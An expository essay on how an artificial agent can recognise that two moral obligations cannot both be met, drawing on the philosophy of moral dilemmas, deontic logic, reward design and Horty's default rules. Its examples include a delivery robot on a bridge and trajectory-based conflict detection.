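# How an artificial agent can recognise that two of its obligations cannot both be met

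## What counts as a conflict between obligations

A moral obligation is something an agent ought to do for moral reasons, such as keeping a promise or rescuing a drowning stranger. Most agents have several obligations at once and can usually meet them all, but sometimes they can't. Philosophers have discussed such cases since Plato, mainly to work out what the person should do and whether she deserves blame afterwards. Engineers who build artificial agents face the same cases, but they first have to work out how a machine could tell that it cannot meet all its obligations. For that they need a definition of conflict precise enough to check.

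### Obligations, conflicts and dilemmas

The word "obligation" covers two different things. A *pro tanto obligation* is a requirement with real moral weight that other requirements may outweigh. An *all-things-considered obligation* is what the agent ought to do once every moral consideration has gone into the balance. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, has a plain example: someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and an accident victim needs her help. The promise is a pro tanto obligation and so is the duty to help. Only helping is obligatory all things considered. The promise hasn't evaporated, though, and she will owe her friend an explanation. (Older writers, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, say "prima facie" instead of "pro tanto", which wrongly suggests that the weaker obligation was an illusion.)

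A *moral conflict* between two obligations, A and B, exists when three conditions hold:

1. The agent can meet A.
2. The agent can meet B.
3. The agent cannot meet both A and B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives essentially this list. The first two conditions separate a conflict from an impossibility. A robot with a flat battery can't fulfil a duty to fetch help, even if it drops its other duties. With more than two obligations, the third condition applies to the whole set. A robot that has promised three deliveries and has enough charge for only two can keep any two of its promises but not all three, so checking obligations two at a time won't reveal the conflict.

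In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lent you a weapon and wants it back when he is no longer in his right mind. You can return it or protect the people he might hurt, but not both. Hardly anyone finds this difficult, because protecting people matters more. The Encyclopedia also points out that you can return the weapon once the owner has recovered.

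Whether returning your friend's weapon conflicts with keeping everyone safe depends on when you must return it. The two obligations conflict if you must return the weapon when your friend asks for it, but not if you only have to return it at some point, because then you can keep everyone safe today and return it next month.

A *genuine moral dilemma* is a moral conflict in which no obligation overrides the others, so whatever the agent does is wrong. The usual candidate comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Her obligations to save each child come from the same principle, and philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

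Giving an agent a ranked list of principles may resolve conflicts like Plato's, but it can't resolve symmetrical ones like Sophie's, where both obligations come from the same principle. Even between different principles, a fixed order is implausible. Preventing harm usually takes priority over keeping a promise, but not when the harm is trivial and the promise is important. Still, symmetry alone doesn't make a case a genuine dilemma. When two strangers are drowning and a swimmer can reach only one, few people would say that she does wrong whichever she saves.

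### Conflicts and ignorance

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and had no one else. On one reading, he lacks information, because he ought to go if he knew he would make a difference to the war and stay if he knew he would make almost none. On another reading, the two obligations weigh the same and no further fact would help. The Encyclopedia calls a conflict epistemic when one obligation prevails but the agent can't tell which, and ontological when neither prevails. Both sides of the philosophical dispute accept that epistemic conflicts happen, but only ontological conflicts would be genuine dilemmas.

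On either reading the student does face a moral conflict, since he can't be in two places. An agent may also not know whether there is a conflict at all. If a robot's camera wrongly shows a person in its way, the robot may report a conflict although it could meet all its obligations. This is a *false alarm*. The opposite error is a *missed conflict*, which can happen without any sense of difficulty. Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, imagine someone who switches on a washing machine without knowing that the power grid is under strain and that the extra load may bring a coal-fired plant into use. She doesn't realise that her comfort now conflicts with her concern for the environment.

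An agent can miss a conflict because it does not know what morality requires, just as it can when it does not know the facts. An agent that worked only from Cephalus's definition of justice would find no conflict in the case of the weapon. It would recognise only one obligation, to pay the debt, and would hand the weapon over.

### Do genuine dilemmas exist?

Despite their many disagreements, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Philosophers began to challenge this assumption seriously in the 1960s. The debate is partly about logic, because some standard principles of the logic of obligation are inconsistent with the existence of dilemmas. It is also about what people feel after acting in such cases and what morality can fairly require of them.

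Williams (1965), in *Ethical Consistency*, complained that moral philosophers had pushed the emotions aside as irrelevant, and he built a case for dilemmas on them. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

1. An agent can do A and can do B but cannot do both, and each seems obligatory.
2. Whichever she does, she will reproach herself afterwards, and it will be rational for her to do so.
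3. Self-reproach is rational only if she acted wrongly.
4. So whichever she does, she acts wrongly.

The second step is plausible. If Sophie felt untroubled after her choice, we would think something was wrong with her.

McConnell disputes the third step, arguing that regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost, even if nobody could have saved it. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain and rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. A defender of dilemmas can answer that the feeling is remorse, which involves believing that one has done wrong. But the defender is then assuming that Sophie has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

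Even guilt doesn't settle whether two obligations conflicted. The Encyclopedia describes a careful driver, within the speed limit and with the right of way, whose car kills a boy sledding out of a side street. The driver couldn't have seen him and did nothing wrong, but he feels guilty, and we would find it odd if he didn't. More recently, Fives (2024) objected that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason.

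Cholbi agrees that the third step fails, but he thinks the deniers haven't adequately explained self-reproach. They tend to explain it by its usefulness. It moves people to make amends, or moves a doctor who has faced too many terrible end-of-life decisions to campaign for better palliative care. This doesn't explain why self-reproach fits what the agent has just done, and most deniers accept that it does. I think this is the best point on the defenders' side, though Cholbi doesn't use it to defend dilemmas. He suggests that we deliberate on the assumption that every apparent dilemma has a solution, and that a very hard case shakes our confidence in that assumption whether or not it is true. On that view, a person can rationally reproach herself without having done wrong, and we don't have to decide whether dilemmas exist.

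Ruth Barcan Marcus, the other well-known defender of the argument from regret, also answered the charge that a moral code with dilemmas in it must be incoherent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance. "Keep your promises" passes that test, but two promises can still clash because a train is late. According to Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Williams also stressed that moral conflict is contingent, meaning that it depends on how the world happens to be. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and be candid with the court. She can do both in a world where clients never commit perjury, but the two duties can conflict when a client does. Designers who prove that a rulebook is consistent in Marcus's sense therefore learn very little about whether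 an agent that follows it will meet a conflict in practice.

Earl Conee firmly rejects the possibility of moral dilemmas, and Vallentyne (1992) reconstructs his argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*. In this argument, an action is obligatory only if the agent must do it to satisfy morality, which means that she does it in *all* of the morally best lives still open to her. There is always at least one best life, and two incompatible actions can't both occur in it, so they can't both be obligatory.

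Vallentyne replies that this assumes a very demanding standard, which only the best lives meet. Conee can relax it and speak of lives that are "good enough", but whether dilemmas are possible then depends on what "good enough" means. If it is comparative, say at least as good as half of the alternatives, then some option always qualifies and dilemmas are impossible. If it is a fixed standard, such as "breaks no promise", then sometimes no option meets it and dilemmas are possible. Conee suspects that people who favour a fixed standard are confusing what is obligatory with what is ideal. Vallentyne answers that they need not confuse the two, since they can agree that an ideal person would give away much of her money, deny that anyone is obliged to, and still hold that sometimes no available option is good enough. I don't think Conee's argument overcomes this reply, because it rules out dilemmas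 only if the moral standard is comparative, which defenders of dilemmas deny.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, instead objects to the idea of such dilemmas on moral grounds. He argues that saying Sophie does wrong whichever child she picks treats a victim as a wrongdoer, by a standard she could not meet. We would object to a legal system that made every possible act a crime, and he thinks we should object here too.

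To turn the complaint into an argument, he starts with any theory that allows genuine dilemmas and also accepts, as he thinks any plausible theory will, that there is something unfair about demanding the impossible. He then constructs a second theory, its "fairer counterpart", which differs in only one way. Wherever the first theory obliges the agent to do A and also obliges her to do B, and she can't do both, the second gives her a single obligation to do A or B. Under the second theory, Sophie must save one of her children, and if she saves one she has done no wrong. Because the second theory differs only in dropping an unfair demand, it is better by the first theory's own standards. He concludes that if we should believe in dilemmas only when the best moral theory has them, we shouldn't believe in them.

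Any reason under the first theory to think it callous for Sophie to choose by tossing a coin also applies under the second, so it doesn't follow that she might as well toss one.

Sayre-McCord's favourite objection to his own argument is that he has described a morality that would be better than the actual one, when he needed to describe the actual one more accurately. Two people who work out what their country's laws are, and then agree that other laws would be fairer, haven't learned that they got the laws wrong. He replies that morality is different from law in this respect. If we find that a different set of principles would be morally better, we have some reason to think that those were the true principles all along. The argument depends mostly on this reply, and a reader who thinks we discover moral facts, whether or not we welcome them, may well reject it. He also concedes that the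 argument won't persuade someone whose most basic principles directly entail incompatible obligations, and he says he is torn over whether a system of principles can be fair or unfair apart from the people who apply it.

### What a designer needs

The dispute is unresolved, but a designer doesn't need to settle it, because the three conditions for a moral conflict don't mention which obligation wins or whether the agent is to blame. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), a design for a learning agent with moral obligations, uses "moral dilemma" in a weak sense, for a conflict between moral requirements, and explicitly leaves open whether a right action exists. Tassella and colleagues review the philosophical debate, then propose an adviser that flags a dilemma whenever no available action meets the standards its user has set. Engineers very often call something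 a dilemma when it is only a moral conflict as defined above, sometimes one with an obvious answer.

Opponents of dilemmas need a *conflict detector* as much as defenders do. This is the part of a system that reports whether the agent can meet all its current obligations. Sayre-McCord's exception clause replaces "do A" and "do B" with "do A or B" only where the agent can't do both, so an agent that followed his fairer theory would first have to find out whether it could. An agent that applies the clause too readily will save one person when it had time to save two. An agent that consults a ranking of obligations too soon can make the same mistake.

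The weak notion also includes cases that some philosophers exclude. McConnell doesn't count a conflict as a genuine dilemma if the agent caused it herself, for instance by making two promises that she knew would clash, but whose fault it was makes no difference to detecting the conflict.

Applying the three conditions to a machine requires a few terms from *reinforcement learning*, a method of training in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Baum and colleagues use a toy world in which the *agent* is a delivery robot that has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, where the people are and whether anyone is in the water. An *action* is a single move, such as a step north, a pause, or pulling out a person within reach. The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each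 action, high for a quick delivery, and training aims at the largest total over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot an action for each state, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of actions starting from the present state.

In this world a person who falls into the water drowns after a certain time unless the robot helps, and if the robot drives onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. If one person is in the water and another is on the bridge, blocking the way, the robot ought to wait and also ought to rescue. Baum and colleagues treat each obligation as a set of trajectories, namely all the ways of carrying it out from the present state. Two obligations conflict when each can be met by some trajectory but no trajectory meets both. If the person on the bridge will step off in time for the robot to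 reach the person in the water, the robot can wait and then rescue, so there is no conflict. Otherwise there is a conflict, even though a snapshot of the two scenes might look exactly the same.

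## Representing obligations so that a conflict can show

A conflict detector needs a representation of the agent's obligations, such as a set of logical formulas, a list of rules or a number for each action. In some representations, no situation counts as a conflict. An agent that uses one of these will never report a conflict, so the lack of a report is not evidence that it can meet all its obligations. Designers can check a representation for this problem before they build anything.

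An agent whose obligations conflict will breach at least one of them, so it needs a logic in which obligations can go unmet. Logicians have developed *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, for this purpose. Engineers usually specify the behaviour of cars and robots in temporal logic, which has formulas for what holds at every future moment and at some future moment. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) explains why "the car ought to stay in its lane" shouldn't be written as "necessarily, the car stays in its lane". Whatever is necessarily true is true, so the obligation would imply that the car does stay in its lane. A car that has left its lane would then contradict its own specification, and since every statement follows from a contradiction, the specification would give no guidance on what the car ought to do next.

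### How two obligations produce a contradiction

OA means "the agent ought to do A" and CA means "the agent can do A". A conflict can be written as OA, OB, and not C(A and B), but these three statements are logically consistent. Even OA and O(not A) don't contradict each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because the negation of OA is "not OA".

The trouble comes from two further principles that most people find plausible. *Agglomeration* is the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. *Ought implies can* is the principle that nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. Let A be waiting in front of the bridge and B be rescuing the person in the water, in a case where the robot has no time for both:

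1. OA.
2. OB.
3. Not C(A and B).
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). This is agglomeration.
5. If O(A and B), then C(A and B). This is "ought implies can", applied to the combined action.
6. O(A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
7. C(A and B), from lines 5 and 6.

Line 7 contradicts line 3. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction must either deny that lines 1 to 3 are ever true together or give up one of the two principles. Opponents of dilemmas, such as Conee, take the first option. According to the Encyclopedia, among defenders of dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can", while Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration.

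Giving up "ought implies can" is the worse choice for a conflict detector, because the detector could no longer distinguish a conflict from a plain impossibility. The robot would have a single obligation to wait and rescue, which it could not meet, and its situation would look like that of the robot with a flat battery.

Agglomeration is easier to give up, at least for pro tanto obligations. The woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a reason to go and a reason to help the accident victim, but it doesn't follow that she has any reason to do both, which is impossible. Agglomeration is much more plausible for all-things-considered obligations, since they are supposed to settle what the agent should do. A designer who uses one symbol O for both kinds will therefore eventually derive the contradiction.

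### Standard deontic logic and its repairs

Standard deontic logic has an axiom that forbids conflicts: if OA, then not O(not A). The axiom is hard to object to because it follows from two principles that look like definitions: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and an action is permitted exactly when it isn't forbidden. The logic also has a principle of *inheritance*, which says that if an agent ought to do A, and doing A necessarily brings about B, then she ought to do B.

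These principles also lead to a contradiction, without using "ought implies can" or agglomeration. The robot ought to rescue. Rescuing makes waiting impossible, so by inheritance it ought not to wait. But it also ought to wait, and the axiom rules out both being true. (Logicians usually restrict inheritance to what follows by logic alone. The Encyclopedia extends it to physical necessity, the kind that matters on the bridge.) Philosophers have mostly debated the first derivation, but the principles in the second are harder to give up.

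Suppose a designer nevertheless deletes the axiom, so that the robot can have an obligation to wait and an obligation not to wait. The rest of the logic is still in place:

1. O(wait).
2. O(not wait).
3. O(wait and not wait), by agglomeration.
4. "Wait and not wait" is a contradiction, so every statement follows from it, including "the parcel goes into the river".
5. O(the parcel goes into the river), by inheritance.

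One conflict thus makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call *deontic explosion*. A program could use the explosion to detect a conflict, since it only happens when obligations clash, but it wouldn't show which obligations are responsible. The robot would also have lost all guidance on matters unrelated to the bridge.

Van Fraassen's *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973) avoids the explosion by dropping agglomeration. On his first proposal, an agent ought to do A if she can't fulfil some imperative without doing A. Each obligation then derives from a single imperative, so "wait" never combines with "rescue". But this also blocks widely accepted reasoning. If a robot ought to take the bridge or the tunnel, and ought to keep off the bridge, it surely ought to take the tunnel, yet neither imperative on its own requires the tunnel.

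He therefore refined the proposal by looking at which imperatives each possible outcome fulfils. The agent ought to do A if some outcome with A fulfils a set of imperatives that no outcome without A fulfils in full. Taking the tunnel fulfils both imperatives, and every other outcome fulfils at most one, so the robot ought to take the tunnel. In the bridge case, waiting fulfils only one imperative and rescuing fulfils only the other, so the robot ought to wait and also ought to rescue. It has no obligation to do both, because no outcome contains both. It also has no obligation to throw the parcel away, because that would fulfil nothing extra.

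Lou Goble's *A Logic for Deontic Dilemmas* (2005) restricts inheritance instead, so that an obligation to do A passes to the logical consequences of A only if A is permitted. The impossible is never permitted, so the derivation above stops before its last line. Inheritance was already in doubt for a reason unrelated to dilemmas. If someone ought to help a man who has been robbed, and helping him entails that someone robbed him, inheritance seems to make the robbery obligatory. But the restriction also blocks some inferences that are useful for planning. A robot that ought to perform a rescue, and also ought not to, can no longer infer from the first obligation that it ought to go to the water's edge.

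John Horty connected van Fraassen's refined proposal with default logic, a method for drawing provisional conclusions from rules that have exceptions. This work led to the system that Baum and colleagues use for their delivery robot. But Horty also developed a different logic of obligation, in which conflicts cannot arise.

### Obligations as what every best action guarantees

That logic is *dominance act utilitarianism*, and engineers have used it to study self-driving cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, describe it as a logic for systems that maximise utility. A *history* is one possible complete course of events, and each history has a numerical value. At any moment the agent chooses between actions, each of which leaves some histories open and closes off others. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do. An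 action is *optimal* if no alternative strictly dominates it. The agent ought to bring about A exactly when every optimal action guarantees A, meaning that A holds in every history the action leaves open.

If the number of available actions is finite, at least one of them is optimal. When an agent ought to bring about A and ought to bring about B, every optimal action guarantees both. The agent can therefore meet both obligations with one action, so they don't conflict. The same reasoning works for any number of obligations.

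If a robot can save either of two swimmers but not both, and each rescue has the value 10, both actions are optimal. The robot has no obligation to save the first swimmer, because one of the optimal actions doesn't guarantee that rescue, and it has no obligation to save the second for the same reason. It ought only to save one or the other, which is also what Sayre-McCord's fairer theory requires of Sophie. If the second rescue has the value 9 instead, the robot ought to save the first swimmer, and nothing in the logic represents any claim the second swimmer had. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an example in which two actions tie for best at one moment, and they conclude that the agent has no obligations at that moment. A supervisor who took this to mean that nothing was at stake could be badly wrong.

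In his argument against dilemmas, Conee also counts as obligatory only what happens in all the best lives. Whether this is the right account of obligation matters to philosophers, but the more pressing problem for an engineer is that a conflict detector using it would never find a conflict.

The logic is still useful for checking cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated into it part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel. They could then derive that a car may follow the rules and still facilitate an accident. They also built a program that takes a model of a car's controller and determines whether the controller has a given obligation. A designer could turn such a program into a conflict detector by keeping a separate list of pro tanto rules and checking whether each rule that applies at a given moment is an obligation in the logic. A rule that applies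 but isn't an obligation has either been outweighed by another consideration or tied with one, unless the designer's values leave it out. The detector would need the list because the logic alone doesn't contain this information.

### Obligations added into one reward

Reinforcement learning offers a quicker way to give an agent moral aims. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a growing body of work that treats moral good and evil as further goals for the agent. Researchers either give these goals a separate reward or combine them with the agent's other goals in a single reward. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives several reward signals, such as a moral one and a practical one. If its designers add these signals together before training, the agent learns from one number that covers both its moral and practical aims.

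A care robot might have two obligations to a patient: to give her medicine on time and to let her sleep. It scores each action from 0 to 10 on each obligation, and its designers count a score of 5 or more as meeting that obligation. Each night it can wake her or let her sleep, and its reward is the sum of the two scores.

| Night and action | Medicine | Sleep | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night, wake her | 10 | 2 | 12 |
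| First night, let her sleep | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Second night, wake her | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Second night, let her sleep | 2 | 7 | 9 |

On the first night the robot can meet either obligation but not both, so there is a moral conflict. On the second night there is none, because waking the patient meets both. But on both nights the total reward is 12 for waking her and 9 for not waking her. A robot that learns only from those totals wakes her both times, and no detector could distinguish the nights using only those totals. If someone asks the robot why it woke her, its only answer is "it maximized the reward", which Knoks and Slavkovik call uninformative. It gives the same answer for the first night, even though it breached an obligation then and arguably owes her an apology.

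Changing the weights doesn't help, because for any weights on medicine and sleep, infinitely many pairs of scores give the same total, and some of them meet both obligations while others don't. A near-tie between the best actions isn't a reliable sign of conflict either. The gap in the example is 3 points with or without a conflict, and two equally fast routes to the pharmacy would tie without raising any moral question.

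The remedy is to keep the scores separate until the detector has checked them. Separating a moral reward from a practical one isn't enough if the moral reward is itself a sum, as it would be here. Each obligation needs its own score and its own standard for what counts as meeting it.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a version of the bridge world that represents obligations as limits on costs. The robot incurs one cost when it pushes a person into the water and another when a person drowns, and the designer sets an upper limit for each. If both limits are zero, a conflict may leave the robot with no permissible action, which is easy to detect. If the designer keeps the limit for pushing at zero but allows one drowning, the robot has a permissible action again. Checking for an empty set of permissible actions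 then no longer reveals the conflict, although someone may still drown.

### Default rules

Horty's theory of reasons, which he sets out in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), keeps obligations separate from the start. A *default rule* derives an obligation from a fact unless a conflicting rule defeats it. A *default theory* has three parts: a set of background facts, a set of default rules and an order of priority among the rules, which may leave some of them unranked. Baum and colleagues give their delivery robot two rules:

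- *Wait*: if there is a person on the bridge, the robot ought to wait.
- *Rescue*: if there is a person drowning, the robot ought to rescue.

The background facts are that someone is on the bridge, that someone is drowning, and that the robot can't both wait and rescue. "Wait" and "rescue" don't logically contradict each other, so the robot has to compute separately that it can't do both in its present state. Without the third fact, both rules apply and the theory contains no conflict.

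A *scenario* is a set of rules that the agent might accept. With two rules there are four scenarios: neither rule, Wait alone, Rescue alone, and both. For each scenario, Horty sorts the rules as follows:

- A rule is *triggered* if its premise follows from the background facts together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario.
- A rule is *conflicted* if the negation of its conclusion follows from the same material.
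- A rule is *defeated* if some triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the background facts, rules out its own.
- A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. The idea is that an ideal reasoner would accept all the good reasons and nothing else. (Horty's full definition also excludes rules that support only one another in a circle, which can't happen here because both premises are facts.)

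Both rules are triggered in all four scenarios because there is a person on the bridge and a person in the water. The other results depend on whether Rescue has priority over Wait.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding without a priority | Defeated if Rescue has priority | Binding if Rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | Wait, Rescue | Wait | Rescue |
| Wait | Rescue | **Wait** | Wait | none |
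| Rescue | Wait | **Rescue** | Wait | **Rescue** |
| Both | Wait, Rescue | none | Wait | none |

An entry is in bold if it matches the scenario in its row, which makes that scenario proper. In the last row, accepting both conclusions contradicts the fact that they exclude each other, so each rule is conflicted and nothing is binding.

Without a priority there are two proper scenarios, one in which the robot waits and one in which it rescues; with the priority, only the second remains. A review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a parallel case about belief. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the rule about Quakers has priority, the only conclusion left is that Nixon was a pacifist. Nothing is lost by setting aside the weaker rule here, because it only supported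 a false guess. But the robot still had a real reason to wait when it acted on a better reason to rescue.

The number of proper scenarios is a poor test for conflict because it reveals only the conflicts that the priorities leave unresolved. Dargasz's learning procedure makes this worse over time. Her agent starts with no rules and at first ignores a drowning person. When a "moral judge" corrects it, it adds a rule and ranks the new rule above those it has just acted on. As it learns more priorities, the test will reveal fewer conflicts, even if the agent's obligations clash as often as before. A detector should therefore ignore the priorities and check whether the background facts allow the agent to meet the conclusions of all the triggered rules together. If they don't, there is a conflict, whichever rule takes priority.

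### Two ways of reading a tie

Each proper scenario generates an *extension*, which is everything that follows from the background facts and the conclusions of the scenario's rules. When there are several proper scenarios, Horty offers two accounts of what the agent ought to do. On the *conflict account*, it ought to do whatever belongs to at least one extension, and on the *disjunctive account*, only what belongs to every extension.

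In the tied bridge case, one extension contains "wait" and the other contains "rescue". On the conflict account, the robot has an obligation to wait and a separate obligation to rescue, but no obligation to do both, because no extension contains both actions. Each extension is consistent, so there is no explosion. On the disjunctive account, the robot has neither obligation, but it ought to do one or the other, because "wait or rescue" follows in both extensions.

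Anyone who implements this from the recent machine ethics papers should be careful, because Baum and colleagues reverse Horty's definitions, and the names only make sense the way Horty uses them. Baum and colleagues use "each" extension for the conflict account and "any" extension for the disjunctive account, and Dargasz repeats this. If "any" means "every", the two definitions are identical. If it means "some", their disjunctive account gives the robot two incompatible obligations, and their conflict account can never produce a conflict.

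Baum and colleagues say that they adopt the disjunctive account, but their procedure follows neither definition. When there are several proper scenarios, the robot picks one at random. A *shield*, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, then blocks every action that doesn't fit that scenario's obligations. On Horty's disjunctive account, the robot could meet either obligation and choose based on its delivery task, but here it must follow the random choice. Dargasz defends the random choice as a way to avoid the paralysis of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. Choosing at random is a reasonable way to act in a tie, but it removes the unchosen obligation from the ones the robot acts on.

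### Choosing a representation

Standard deontic logic works well for a rulebook that is supposed to be free of conflicts, because any contradiction is then a drafting error that its writers want to find before anyone uses the rules. The logic is a poor choice for an agent that has to keep working after a conflict has occurred.

The best argument for the logic of optimal actions is that people consult moral theories to find out what to do. The Encyclopedia notes that a theory with genuine dilemmas fails to be "uniquely action-guiding", because it recommends incompatible actions. Obligations that hold in every optimal action can't require incompatible actions. This is a good reason to use the logic for all-things-considered obligations, but not for pro tanto obligations, which can conflict without anything having gone wrong.

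A single reward works with standard training methods and can take account of how likely a rescue is to succeed and how much harm a delay would do. Baum and colleagues object that it assumes designers can put numbers on the moral quality of actions, which many philosophers doubt. Their own rules avoid the numbers and give the agent reasons it can cite, such as "a person was drowning". But with a fixed priority for rescue, the robot would favour a nearly hopeless rescue over someone's safety on the bridge. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the approach. Horty also allows priorities that depend on reasons, which could reduce this problem, though somebody still has to supply those reasons.

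Designers can combine these approaches by keeping a list of pro tanto obligations to detect conflicts and using a ranking, a value function or a reward to decide what the agent does. Baum and colleagues' robot already does part of this. It derives its obligations from rules, then pursues its reward among the actions that the shield leaves open. Before it applies any priority, it also works out which obligations it can't act on together and adds this to the background facts, so it could report the conflict at that point with little extra work.

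## Testing whether both obligations can be met

The delivery robot can derive "wait" and "rescue" from its rules, but it has to compute separately whether it can do both. Baum and colleagues give it a quick procedure that compares only the robot's possible next moves. The procedure finds the conflict in their example, but in other cases it finds a conflict late or not at all.

### The test on the bridge

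The bridge world is a grid with land along its northern and southern edges, water between them, and a narrow bridge joining the two shores. The robot starts on a random square of the northern shore, and its destination is a random square in the south. On each turn it can move north, south, east or west, stay where it is, or pull a person out of a neighbouring water square. People wander about the grid and sometimes fall off the bridge. In the version Dargasz programmed, a designer can add a second and a third bridge and set how long a person survives in the water.

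Suppose the robot stands at the northern end of the bridge with someone on the bridge in front of it, and another person is drowning further south. The robot then does the following:

1. It lists the obligations that apply, which are Wait and Rescue.
2. For each obligation, it takes the set of trajectories that fulfil it from the present state.
3. It keeps only the first action of each trajectory.
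4. It looks for an action that belongs to every set. If there is none, it reports a conflict.

There is no time to spare, so every successful rescue begins with a move south, while waiting can begin with any action except that one. The two sets of first actions, {south} and {north, east, west, stay, pull out}, have no member in common, so the robot adds "not (wait and rescue)" to the background facts of its default theory. If it has no priority between the rules and happens to pick Wait, its shield removes the move south and leaves the other five actions.

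If the robot had a few turns to spare, it could stay put at first and still carry out a rescue. "Stay" would then belong to both sets, and the robot would find no conflict.

If the sets are complete, an empty intersection proves a conflict, because any trajectory that fulfilled both obligations would begin with an action in both sets. But completeness is hard to achieve. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot already has the right set for every obligation in every state, and leave learning these sets to future work. Dargasz puts only one action in the set for a rescue, the one a trained policy prefers, which can produce conflicts that a more tolerant standard would not.

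The procedure also reports a conflict when one of the obligations is impossible on its own. If the robot is too far away to save the drowning person, no trajectory fulfils Rescue. The set of first actions for Rescue is then empty, and so is its intersection with any other set. The robot would report that rescuing conflicts with waiting, although waiting isn't what prevents the rescue. To avoid this, a detector should first check each obligation alone and set aside any that the agent can't meet.

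### A shared first action without a shared trajectory

It is half past eight, and a man has promised to get his mother to the hospital and his daughter to school by nine. He needs a minute to get everyone out of the house and to the gate. The hospital is 29 minutes east of the gate and the school is 29 minutes west, so he can keep either promise but not both. Yet both trips begin with "leave the house", so the test finds a shared action and reports no conflict. The intersection becomes empty only at the gate, where one trip continues east and the other west.

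Here the test is a minute late. If the road forked after twenty minutes, the test would be more than twenty minutes late, and he would have lost the chance to warn the school or the hospital before setting off.

A late report does more harm when the agent could have avoided the conflict. For example, a bridge world might have two bridges and a person in the water who will drown unless the robot gets her out within ten actions. Rescuing her by either bridge takes exactly ten. The route over the western bridge begins with a move south, but a man stands four squares along it and won't move. The route over the eastern bridge begins with a move east and is clear. As in Dargasz's version, the robot's only obligation to the man is not to push him into the water.

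At the start, the robot can begin a rescue by moving south or east, and neither move pushes anyone yet, so the test correctly reports no conflict. But the test also allows the robot to move south. Once it does, turning back would take two moves that it can't spare, so the robot has created a real conflict. The test still reports no conflict, because another move south continues a rescue and pushes nobody. The intersection is empty only after three moves, when the robot is next to the man and can no longer use the other bridge.

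In Dargasz's worked example, the robot detects the conflict only once it is standing next to the person on the bridge. The part of her program that prevents pushing doesn't look ahead, so the robot may walk up to someone. She defends this as a reasonable reading of the duty, but says looking ahead would be preferable where designers want a more cautious robot.

Without a deadline, the test may never find the conflict. Dargasz also describes a variant in which people can't get out of the water by themselves but don't drown. If there is only one bridge and the man on it will never leave, the robot can't rescue the person beyond him without pushing him in. But staying put pushes nobody, and it is always a possible start to a rescue because the robot could force its way past the man later. Both sets of actions therefore include "stay" on every turn, so the robot could stand there for ever without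 reporting a conflict.

### Testing whole trajectories

All these errors come from discarding too much of each trajectory before comparing them. The detector should first look for trajectories that fulfil both obligations, then take the first action of each one it finds. With two bridges, every trajectory that saves the woman and spares the man begins with a move east, so the detector excludes the move south.

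Listing all the trajectories isn't practical, since six actions over ten turns already give about 60 million sequences. A robot with a model of its world can work backwards through the states instead, as long as each obligation says that something must never happen. "Never push anyone" has this form. So does "rescue her within ten actions" if each state includes the time left, because it then means "never reach a state in which she has drowned". The procedure is:

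1. Mark every state in which something forbidden has happened.
2. Mark every state in which all the available actions lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.
4. If the present state is marked, the robot can't meet all its obligations.

The robot marks the state in which it stands next to the man, because moving south pushes him in and anything else lets the woman drown. It then works back along the western bridge, marking states as far as the square it reaches with its first move south. It doesn't mark the starting state, because moving east from there leads to an unmarked state. If an obligation has no deadline, the robot also has to check that some path through unmarked states leads to the rescue.

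A shield can use the same marks. According to *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), a sound shield is minimally interfering if it removes an action only when taking that action would make the requirement impossible to guarantee. If the requirement includes both obligations, such a shield removes the move south at the start and keeps the move east.

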